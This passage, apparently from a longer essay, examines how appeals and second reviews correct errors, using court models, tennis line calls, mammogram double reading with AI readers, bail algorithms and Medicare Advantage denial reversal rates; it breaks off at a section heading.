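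Such audits could reveal faults that no single case would show. If a system wrongly refuses 3% of applicants overall but 12% of those with foreign medical records, a judge can't tell this from one refusal. But a good average doesn't make a particular refusal right, and the veterans' board shows how an agency can produce an impressive accuracy figure without correcting much. If courts defer to agencies with good audits, agencies will have another reason to want flattering ones. The proposal therefore depends heavily on who does the audits and whether outsiders can repeat them.

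### How the threat of appeal changes decisions

Quality assurance improves decisions by giving people information, while appeals may improve them by giving people an incentive to decide correctly. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models a judge who knows the right decision but would prefer another, perhaps because of sympathy or a bribe. In this model appeals mainly prevent errors, whereas Shavell's 1995 model treated them as a way to correct errors after the event.

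Suppose the right award in a lawsuit is $100,000, but the judge wants to award only $60,000. An appeal costs each side $10,000, and the appeal court always gets the amount right. If the judge awards less than $90,000, the plaintiff gains by appealing. The judge knows this and awards exactly $90,000, so nobody appeals. The appeal court has raised the award by $30,000 without hearing a case. Its recovery rate is zero, so anyone who judged it by that rate would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

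In general, if the right decision is *d*ₛ and an appeal costs *c*, the judge picks the decision they like best between *d*ₛ − *c* and *d*ₛ + *c*. Cheaper appeals therefore bring decisions closer to the right one. If appeals cost $5,000, the award rises to $95,000. If the state paid the whole cost, the judge would award the full $100,000, so nobody would appeal and the subsidy would cost the state nothing.

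Random audits can also discourage judges from making bad decisions, but they cost money even when every judge decides well. Appeals cost less in this model because the losing party already knows whether the decision is bad and needs to appeal only if it is. This advantage disappears if the people affected don't recognise a bad decision or can't afford to challenge it, as with many tenants and debtors in state courts.

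Shavell also considers what happens when judges can't predict who will appeal. Some appeals then take place, and they may cost more than the better decisions are worth. Judges still move toward the right decision, and they move further if a reversal hurts them more. Where only one person can appeal, as in a claim for benefits, the threat of appeal does nothing to stop decisions that wrongly favour that person. If the appeal judges share the trial judge's preferences, the threat has no effect.

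In Shavell's model, the judge knows the right answer and needs an incentive to give it. Many real decision-makers have to work out the answer, which takes effort, and they may put in less if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Economists call this free-riding. Bator had a similar worry about trial judges who knew they wouldn't have the last word.

Suppose an examiner gets 2% of cases wrong when careful and 10% wrong when careless. The examiner values a correct final result at 100 points, and being careful takes effort equivalent to losing 5 points per case. Without review, care adds 8 percentage points of accuracy, worth 8 points, so the examiner is careful. Now add a reviewer who corrects half of all errors and never overturns a correct decision. Care then improves the final result by only 4 percentage points, worth 4 points, so the examiner stops being careful. The final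 error rate rises from 2% without review to 5% with it.

The result changes if the examiner dislikes being overruled. Care reduces the chance of a reversal from 5% to 1%, so it becomes worthwhile again if the examiner loses more than 25 points for each reversal. The final error rate then falls to 1%. Whether review makes people careful or lazy therefore depends largely on how much a reversal bothers them. It may bother some judges very little. Shavell cites work by Gilat Levy on judges who invite appeals to show off their talent.

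Professional tennis provides some field evidence. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call and have Hawk-Eye, an electronic ball-tracking system, decide whether the ball was in or out. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), David Almog and colleagues compared umpires' calls before and after Hawk-Eye was introduced. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, whereas free-riding would have led to more.

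Umpires also called more balls in, which shifted their mistakes from wrong "out" calls towards missed ones. Almog and colleagues attribute this to umpires' dislike of being overruled, which seems to be stronger for a wrong "out" call. Such a call can stop a rally that should have continued, and the crowd then sees the proof on a screen. Stith predicted a similar tilt among trial judges, who can avoid a reversal by ruling for the defendant.

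An organisation that adds a reviewer should therefore check which kinds of error its first decision-makers have started to make, as well as how many. In tennis the two kinds of error do fairly similar harm, so fewer mistakes probably meant better umpiring. Among doctors reading cancer scans, a similar shift from one kind of error to the other could do more harm than good even if total errors fell. Tennis is also an unusually favourable setting, because the reviewer is fast and very accurate and everybody sees the result. A benefits examiner whose decision is reversed eight months later may never hear about it.

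### The person wronged today

If an agency wrongly refuses a veteran's pension, the veteran gains nothing from better decisions next year. This is the main objection to judging review by its effect on later decisions. The objection is especially strong when the agency knows about the error, because the agency is then using the veteran's case to help others without paying the veteran the money they are owed.

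Mashaw offered part of a reply in 2021, when ACUS was preparing its new recommendation. In *Comment from Senior Fellow Jerry L. Mashaw on Quality Assurance Systems*, he noted that state examiners make most Social Security disability decisions and that the vast majority are never appealed. For those cases, which include every grant and most refusals, quality assurance is the only check. A system that relied on appeals would also leave most wronged people with nothing and would continue to wrong others.

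That is a good reason to have quality assurance alongside appeals, but not to abolish appeals. ACUS describes quality assurance as a supplement to them. It suggests that agencies consider reviewing some decisions before they take effect, to correct errors in time, and consider reporting errors in issued decisions to officials who can correct them. Early review doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the errors, since the veterans' board already reviewed drafts before issuing them.

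When review makes an agency's first decisions more accurate, the break-even ratio rises, so the agency should require stronger evidence before a reviewer replaces one. It should still keep sampling first decisions to see where errors come from.

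## Whether a second reviewer judges better than the first

Fresh review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the first decision-maker on the cases under review. The reviewer may be more skilled, or may know something that the first decision-maker didn't. A reviewer with neither advantage can still help, but only if the two make mistakes on different cases and somebody combines their opinions.

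Researchers can test for each advantage separately. To compare skill, they can have both people judge the same cases on the same evidence, without conferring, and check the answers against the truth. To test whether extra information matters, they can remove it and see whether the reviewer's lead disappears. To test whether the two people make different mistakes, they can count the cases both get wrong. If each gets 20% of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4% of cases. If both are wrong in 15%, the second opinion will be right in only a quarter of the cases the first person gets wrong.

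### Panels and shared errors

In theory, combining opinions works very well. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Most of that gain can disappear if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of cases are straightforward, and each judge gets 95% of those right. The other 20% involve a misleading document, and each judge gets 20% of those right. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of three is now right only 81.5% of the time. Adding more judges lowers accuracy slightly, to about 81.1% for a majority of five and almost exactly 80% for a huge panel, which would get nearly every straightforward case right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

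Even when errors are independent, a court may not need three appeal judges. Levmore points out in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* that if two equally good judges disagree, their votes cancel out and the result depends on the third, who is still right only 80% of the time, no more often than the first judge. Levmore would have a single judge hear most appeals. If that judge agreed with the trial judge, the case would end there. If not, a second appeal judge would join, and the majority of the three, including the trial judge, would decide.

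The table compares this procedure with two others for 1,000 cases, assuming that every judge is right 80% of the time and errs independently.

| Who decides the appeal | Recoveries | Wrongful reversals | Right decisions afterwards | Appeal judges per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One appeal judge alone | 160 | 160 | 800 | 1 |
| One appeal judge, plus another if the first wants to reverse | 128 | 32 | 896 | 1.32 |
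| Three appeal judges, ignoring the trial judge's view | about 179 | about 83 | 896 | 3 |

Levmore's procedure is as accurate as the panel of three but uses less than half as many appeal judges. It also overturns far fewer correct decisions, because two appeal judges have to make the same mistake to overturn one. But it gives the trial judge's view as much weight as an appeal judge's. The majority in *Salve Regina* would probably have objected to that on questions of law, because it thought appeal judges had better conditions for deciding them correctly. An appeal court may also want more judges when it is making a rule that will last for decades.

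A majority can also agree on a result without agreeing on a reason. Suppose one judge votes to overturn a conviction because the police search was illegal, a second votes to overturn it because the confession was forced, and a third votes to uphold it. The court overturns the conviction by two votes to one, although a majority rejects each argument for doing so. In *Fractured Majorities and Their Reasons*, Levmore argues that people who trust majorities should also count votes on the reasons, and that one judge may sometimes be more reliable than a 2–1 majority.

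Some evidence from real courts suggests that bigger panels don't help. In *Trial and Error*, Halberstam found that larger panels of high-court judges in US states reverse lower courts more often than smaller panels do. Assuming that high courts are usually right, he takes this as a sign that adding judges lowers the quality of their decisions. But a count of reversals doesn't show directly which reversals were mistakes.

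### Reviewing an auditor's work

Audit firms usually have someone more senior review the working papers, the files in which auditors record their tests and conclusions, instead of asking several equals to vote. *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) describes an experiment which suggests that the two ranks notice different things, rather than the senior person simply being better at the job.

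In part of the experiment, managers and seniors, who are lower-ranking auditors, worked individually, and the researchers then combined their results as if they had worked in teams. The seniors found more of the mechanical errors, and the managers found more of the conceptual ones. A mechanical error might be a wrong total, and a conceptual one the wrong method for valuing stock.

Suppose a senior catches 60% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, while a manager catches 30% and 60%. If a file contains equal numbers of each, either person working alone catches 45% of the errors. If reviewers work independently, two seniors together catch 67.5%, while a senior and a manager catch 72%, because the manager is better at catching the conceptual errors that the senior more often misses.

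In an experiment described in the Journal of Accountancy, 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed a set of hypothetical working papers. Those who checked only one kind of work took longer on average and had a higher error rate than those who reviewed everything. Reviewers who are good at spotting different errors may therefore still do best when each reads the whole file.

A firm also needs to know how often its reviewers spoil sound judgments, which a count of the errors they catch doesn't show.

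### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence on both kinds of mistake, because many missed cancers are found within a few years. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram, a breast X-ray, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a programme can recall her anyway, ask the two readers to agree on a decision, or have a third reader decide.

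In Norway, two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and any score of 2 or more sends the case to a consensus discussion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women screened this way. Screening found 3,024 cancers, and one of the two radiologists had scored 697 of them (23%) as normal. A single radiologist picked at random would therefore have flagged about 2,676, so the second radiologist added roughly 13%. That is within the 6% to 15% range that *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) gives for double reading without arbitration.

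These extra cancers in Norway don't show that second readers are better, because two radiologists will find more cancers together if they miss different ones. An audit at King's College Hospital in London did find a difference between first and second readers, although it covered few disputed cases. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that the readers disagreed on 57 of 670 cancers and that the second reader had spotted 69% of those 57.

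Double reading also produces many false alarms. In the Norwegian consensus discussions, radiologists considered about 50,000 women and cleared 30,242 of them. Of the women cleared, 117 developed cancer before their next screening, and the next screening found cancer in another 277. Their odds of developing cancer between screenings were 2.4 times those of women whom both radiologists had passed. The radiologists therefore discarded useful information when they dismissed the first suspicions.

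But recalling everyone would have meant recalling about 77 more women for each of those 394 cancers, compared with six or seven for each cancer the programme did find. The programme might still not have found all 394, since some may have been too small to see or not yet there.

*Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) describes a British service, covering Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, in which a third reader settled disagreements.

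| Service and rule | Disputed cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, consensus | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 |
| Northern Ireland (one unit), consensus | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 |
| Coventry area, third reader | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 |

Between 8% and 13% of the women recalled after a disagreement had cancer. These figures don't show which rule is best, because the services screened different women with different readers and may have sent different kinds of cases to discussion. To compare the rules fairly, researchers would need to apply several of them to the same women and follow the women up.

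### An AI system as one of the readers

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second human reader with Google's AI system. Following each centre's rules, pairs of human readers arbitrated only the disagreements from one centre and every proposed recall from the other. The team, which included Google staff, followed 45,602 women for 39 months, 723 of whom had a cancer found at screening, between screenings or at the next round.

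The figures below are calculated from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report.

| Readers | Rule | Cancer cases recalled (of 723) | False recalls (of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Either reader can recall | about 403 | about 3,900 |
| Two people | Arbitration | about 347 | about 1,570 |
| One person and AI | Either reader can recall | about 473 | about 5,300 |
| One person and AI | Arbitration | about 356 | about 1,440 |

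With two human readers, arbitration prevented about 42 false recalls for each cancer case it dismissed. With one human reader and AI, it prevented about 33. A programme that considers a missed cancer more than 42 times as bad as a false recall should therefore recall whenever either reader flags a case, under both arrangements. A programme that considers it 20 times as bad should keep arbitration under both.

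The AI system flagged different cases from the human readers. Before arbitration, two human readers had flagged about 14% of the cancers that were diagnosed only later, while a person and AI together had flagged about 33%. After arbitration, the figures were about 6% and 8%. The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms, but also most of the advantage of pairing a person with AI.

Arbitrators overruled the AI system's correct recall of 93 women with cancer. Experts had marked the cancer's position in 84 of these cases. In 36 of the 84, the AI system had pointed to the wrong place, so a recall might not have led to a diagnosis. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Earlier mammograms were available for three quarters of the 93 women, and arbitrators often said that these images had changed their decision. Arbitrators can therefore have extra information and still decide wrongly.

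The two arrangements had similar final results. Sensitivity, the share of cancer cases recalled, was 1.2 percentage points higher with AI, which could be due to chance. The main benefit of AI was that human readers did 46% fewer initial readings, though there were 53% more arbitrations. The comparison may slightly favour the human readers, because the original screening decisions determined which cancers counted as screen-detected. The human pair had therefore, by definition, flagged all of those cancers before arbitration.

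Studies that stop before arbitration can make AI look more useful than it would after arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, at sites that arbitrate all recalls, replacing one human reader with AI raised pre-arbitration detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The London results suggest that arbitration may remove much of such a gain. The UK's EDITH trial, which will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, should provide prospective evidence, according to HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload*.

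In routine double reading, the readers typically work independently. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a French experiment that tested review directly by showing second readers the first reader's marks. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by another radiologist or an AI system. One of the researchers came from the AI system's maker.

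| | Right after second reading | Wrong after second reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading right | 1,246 | 68 |
| First reading wrong | 213 | 233 |

The recovery rate was about 48% and the harm rate about 5%. Their ratio, just over nine, was well above the break-even ratio of about three, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 82.9%. Most of the benefit came from correcting false alarms. Second readers found 20 cancers the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 the first reader had marked.

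The radiologists were better at correcting the AI system's errors than other radiologists' errors. But the final decisions were less accurate when the AI system read first, because it had raised more false alarms than they could remove. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these rates can't be applied directly to a national programme.

### Overruling a statistical prediction

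Managers and judges often know things that a statistical prediction leaves out, whereas radiologists and AI systems look at the same image. This extra knowledge is the usual argument for letting managers and judges overrule the prediction. In that arrangement, the prediction is the first decision and the person is the reviewer.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation, but Hoffman and colleagues found that those who did so most often made worse hires on average, even when the applicants were similar. Their hires should have been better if managers overruled the test mainly because they had noticed something useful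 about a candidate.

Some of the exceptions may still have been right. A manager who overruled the test twelve times might have been right twice. Staying in a job is also an imperfect measure of how well somebody does it, and a manager may have cared about something else.

In the US, bail judges face a similar choice when an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. The law required them to consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date or be arrested again, so the researchers could score their decisions against a single aim.

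Even then, comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of 100 defendants, they compared those 83 with the 83 the algorithm rated safest.

Some of those 83 would be people the judge had detained, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from the most lenient judges, who released nearly everybody with low risk scores, to a release rate of 100%.

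On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made override decisions no better than random ones.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They didn't have more experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

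Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions using only the facts the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, which suggests they were using helpful information beyond those facts. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

In a survey, the better judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. These judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

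A recommendation can also affect a judge's decision in ways that have little to do with the information it provides. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive one. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases, possibly because it made leniency less risky for the judge. A judge's agreement with a recommendation they have already seen is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

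The bail results support letting some judges override and restraining others, but a court would struggle to tell which judges belong in which group. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably how well any particular judge had done. Restricting the reasons for overriding may be easier. For example, a court could accept evidence of a defendant's mental health needs as a reason, but not an out-of-state address alone.

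## What the share of overturned decisions reveals

The reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that a reviewer overturns. Organisations often publish it and little else, but it depends on how many first decisions were wrong, which of them people appealed, and how often the reviewer makes mistakes. If an insurer overturns 80% of the refusals that patients appeal, a critic may conclude that most of its refusals are wrong, while a defender may answer that patients appeal only the bad ones, and either could be right.

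### Three agencies with the same reversal rate

Suppose three agencies each refuse 1,000 claims. At each agency, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 50 | 600 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals that people appeal | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Right refusals that people appeal | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Recoveries | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Wrongful reversals | 2 | 2 | 40 |
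| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 14 | 564 | 40 |

Agencies A and B have equally good reviewers, who overturn 95% of the wrong refusals they see and 20% of the right ones. But 5% of A's refusals are wrong, compared with 60% of B's. Most of the people A wrongly refused appealed, while fewer than 7% of those B wrongly refused did. Agency C's original decisions were all correct, but its reviewer introduced errors by granting appeals, perhaps because granting an appeal takes less work than explaining a denial.

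In general, let *a* be base accuracy, *w* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *v* the share of right decisions that people appeal. If the reviewer overturns a share *r* of the wrong decisions it sees and a share *h* of the right ones, then

reversal rate = [(1 − *a*)*wr* + *avh*] / [(1 − *a*)*w* + *av*]

The denominator of this fraction is the share of all decisions that people appeal. An organisation that publishes both its appeal rate and its reversal rate therefore gives outsiders two equations with five unknowns.

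### Shavell's case for letting losers choose

Defenders of high reversal rates can cite an economic model. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that losing parties know something about whether the court wronged them, so if they decide when to appeal, the higher court spends its time on the cases most likely to contain errors. Appeals also add costs only in the cases where someone brings one, while more careful trials would add costs to every case.

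The model works even if losers aren't certain that the court was wrong, as long as a wronged party has a better chance of winning an appeal than other losers do. Suppose a reversal is worth $100,000 to the loser, and the appeal court overturns 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $80,000 on average to somebody the court wronged and $20,000 to somebody it didn't. If lawyers cost $10,000, both will appeal. A court fee of $30,000 raises the total cost to $40,000, so only the wronged party will appeal. If lawyers cost $90,000, nobody will appeal, but a $50,000 subsidy would lower the cost to $40,000, and again only the wronged party would appeal.

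In 1,000 cases with a base accuracy of 90%, the fee changes the results as follows:

| Who appeals | Appeals | Recoveries | Wrongful reversals | Right decisions afterwards | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every loser | 1,000 | 80 | 180 | 800 | 26% |
| Only wronged losers | 100 | 80 | 0 | 980 | 80% |

When everyone appeals, this court does more harm than good, because its recovery rate is only four times its harm rate and would have to be nine times to break even. The fee makes the court useful at a tenth of the cost and triples the reversal rate, even though the trial judges are as accurate as before.

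The fee works this well only if everyone can pay it and has the same amount at stake. A tenant wrongly denied $5,000 would give up at a much lower fee than a company that had rightly lost $1 million.

### Should a court treat an appeal as evidence of error?

The example assumes that the appeal court learns nothing from the fact that somebody appealed. Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that Shavell had treated judges as automatons. If only parties wronged by the trial court appeal, a judge who wants to reach the right answer should overturn every appealed decision without reviewing the case.

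Losing parties will eventually notice that an appeal is sure to succeed. Those whom the trial court correctly ruled against will then appeal too, since they can spend $40,000 to win a certain $100,000, and the fee will no longer separate them from those it wrongly ruled against. A higher fee wouldn't help, because both groups now have the same chance of winning. The state can't charge undeserving appellants more either, because it doesn't know who they are. Schwartz doubted that there was any stable outcome.

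Schwartz also complained that in Shavell's model, losers choose whether to appeal, but the set of cases that reach trial is fixed. More accurate trials might, for example, discourage people from bringing weak lawsuits. Schwartz thought the model overstated the benefits of appeals relative to those of improving trials because it left out such effects.

Shavell had anticipated the inference problem, and his article proposed procedural rules that would forbid appeal judges to consider the fact of an appeal. Schwartz answered that a rational judge would have no reason to obey such a rule once the appeal had arrived. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) agreed that the dispute was essentially about whether appeal judges look only at what happened at trial, but he did not see the criticisms as a problem.

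Shavell's rule seems workable in courts, where appeal judges usually have to identify an error and explain it in writing, which is hard to do if there isn't one. It is less clear that the rule would hold for an insurer reconsidering its own refusals, since paying for a $112 walking frame may be cheaper than arguing about it.

### A cheaper first look

Many losing parties have only a vague idea of their chances on appeal. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) therefore considers discretionary review, in which the appeal court briefly looks at a case to decide whether to hear it in full.

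In his example, a full appeal costs the two sides and the court $100,000 in total, a quick look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The quick look shows whether the chance of reversal is 90% or 10%. A full appeal is worth its cost only if the chance is 90%. It is then worth $225,000 on average, or $125,000 after subtracting the cost of the appeal.

A loser who starts with a 50% chance of winning a full appeal has an expected gain of 50% × $250,000 − $100,000 = $25,000 from going straight to one. With a quick look first, there is a 50% chance of good news, so the expected gain is 50% × $125,000 − $20,000 = $42,500. The quick look is better because it avoids a $100,000 appeal whenever the news is bad.

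With these figures, a loser whose chance of success is below about 23% should give up, one between 23% and 69% should ask for a quick look, and one above 69% should go straight to a full appeal. Shavell suggested letting losers choose between the two routes, since they are the ones with some idea of their chances. He found no legal system that offered both.

Appellants may still make socially poor choices because they don't pay all the costs. If the appellant's share of the $100,000 is $40,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000 to them, they will appeal whenever their chance of winning is above 16%. An appeal without a quick look is socially worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. A $60,000 fee would raise the appellant's threshold to 40%, although Shavell saw serious obstacles to setting such fees in practice.

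About three quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to Shavell. This could mean that trial judges are good, that appeals are too cheap, or that appeal courts defer too much. In his example, full appeals that follow a favorable quick look succeed 90% of the time. If a country introduced quick looks, its reversal rate on full appeals could therefore rise sharply even if its trial judges got no worse.

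A difference between two reversal rates is just as hard to interpret. The law professors Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg found that in US federal civil cases, losing defendants won 31% of their appeals from jury trials, while losing plaintiffs won 13%. Juries may make more mistakes against defendants, defendants may choose their appeals more carefully, or appeal judges may wrongly suspect juries of favouring plaintiffs. Clermont and Eisenberg concluded that the choice of cases could not explain the whole gap and attributed it to appeal judges' attitudes. Settling the question would require finding out which verdicts were wrong.

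### Refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers

Somebody did check in one case, US health insurance. Medicare is the federal programme for older people and some disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide its benefits for a fixed payment per member, so they may profit from refusing care. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment.

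In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

Multiplying the two percentages shows that the insurers overturned 9.3% of all their refusals. The error rate was 9.3% if those were the only wrong refusals, and 97.8% if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong. The published figures can't narrow this range, and even the lower end assumes that the insurers were right to overturn those refusals.

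That last assumption is doubtful. *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives the example of an insurer that pays for outside care only with a referral. If the doctor forgets to send the referral, the insurer refuses the request, then approves it when the doctor appeals and attaches the referral. The refusal was right given the information the insurer had, but wrong given the full facts. As with Roy Criner's conviction, the count of errors depends on which of these standards is used.

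The defenders' explanation, that patients appeal only the bad refusals, can't fully account for the figures either. If fewer appeals meant more careful ones, insurers with few appeals should lose most of them. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed just 1.6% of refusals in 2024, the lowest share of any large insurer, yet they also had the lowest success rate, at 51.0%. Centene overturned 95.5% of the refusals its members appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. These comparisons are rough, because Kaiser generally operates its own hospitals, which KFF notes is unusual, and traditional Medicare requires approval for only a few services.

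Selection also affects later rounds of appeal. Between 2014 and 2016, insurers overturned 75% of the refusals that people appealed to them, while independent reviewers at various levels overturned only 10% to 27%. Insurers had already reconsidered many of the independent reviewers' cases and refused them again, so most of the appeals that were easy to win had already succeeded. The lower rates therefore don't show that the independent reviewers were harsher.

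### What a random sample found

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) avoided the problem by drawing its own random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Removing ineligible cases left 430. Coding experts checked each against Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records in 162 cases where the answer depended on medical need.

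The investigators estimated that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In one case, an insurer had refused a walking frame to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. In another case, the insurer asked for records that were already in the file.

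In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of prior authorization refusals and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers overturned a little over 6% of all refusals. If all the overturned refusals were wrong and the 13% estimate holds for the whole year, about another 7% of refusals were wrong but stood. That equals about 8% of the refusals that nobody appealed.

An appealed refusal was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be wrong as one that nobody appealed. The defenders are right that people choose their appeals well, and treating the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated errors about sixfold. But more than half of the wrong refusals were never overturned, so the critics are right that appeals leave many patients without care they should have had. If insurers overturned some correct refusals because new documents arrived, even more of the wrong ones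 were left in place.

Appeals overturned a far smaller share of refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. The sample suggested that 18% of these refusals were wrong, often because a clerk had missed a document or someone had misprogrammed a computer. In 2018, insurers overturned 258,524 of 56.2 million payment refusals on appeal, or about 0.5%. Doctors and hospitals in an insurer's network use a separate dispute process, which may have corrected other wrong refusals.

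The estimates are limited because investigators could see only the records insurers sent them and couldn't always tell whether the government would allow an insurer's stricter medical criteria. Whenever a doctor thought the insurer should have approved the care, a panel of three doctors discussed the case, but a doctor who agreed with the insurer didn't have to consult anyone. The extra check was therefore more likely to lower the 13% than to raise it.

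### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

A well-known claim about the algorithm nH Predict is based on the same mistake about reversal rates. The algorithm, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of care they will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth after it stopped paying for his rehabilitation.

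News stories and social media posts often repeat that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that insurers overturned about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both allegations are true, patients appealed 200 of every 100,000 refusals and won 180. Insurers upheld the other 20, and patients never appealed the remaining 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

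HEALTH CARE un-covered also argues that the errors are overwhelmingly refusals of necessary care. Appeals can't show this, because patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for more care than they need, so any errors of that kind go uncounted.

Government data on naviHealth are more reliable but concern a different decision, whether to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12% of admission requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were appealed. For appealed refusals by naviHealth, the overturn rate was 97%. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* cites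 the 95% as support for doctors' long-standing complaint that patients are going without necessary care.

These figures show a serious problem, but they don't show that 95% of the refusals were wrong. Insurers overturned about 17% of all their refusals for nursing facilities (95% of the 18% that were appealed), which is more than the 13% error rate in the random sample even before counting any wrong refusals that nobody appealed. The reversal rate also varied greatly with the type of care. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same insurers overturned 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term hospital care. For rehabilitation, individual insurers' rates ranged from 14% to 86%.

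The lawsuit may produce better evidence. NaviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the tool to replace doctors. Evidence that staff had to follow the projection whatever a patient's doctor advised would be relevant to all the refusals, including those nobody appealed.

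Disputes over Medicare audits involve a similar confusion. Medicare hires outside auditors to find payments it shouldn't have made and pays them a share of the money they recover. Hospitals can appeal the findings. Suppose the auditors report 10,000 improper payments, and hospitals appeal 1,000 and win 500. The hospitals can complain that the auditors are wrong half the time, and the auditors can reply that 95% of their findings stood. Neither figure is the error rate, because some of the findings that weren't appealed may also be wrong. A hospital may accept a wrong finding over $80 if an appeal would cost more.

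### Balls and strikes

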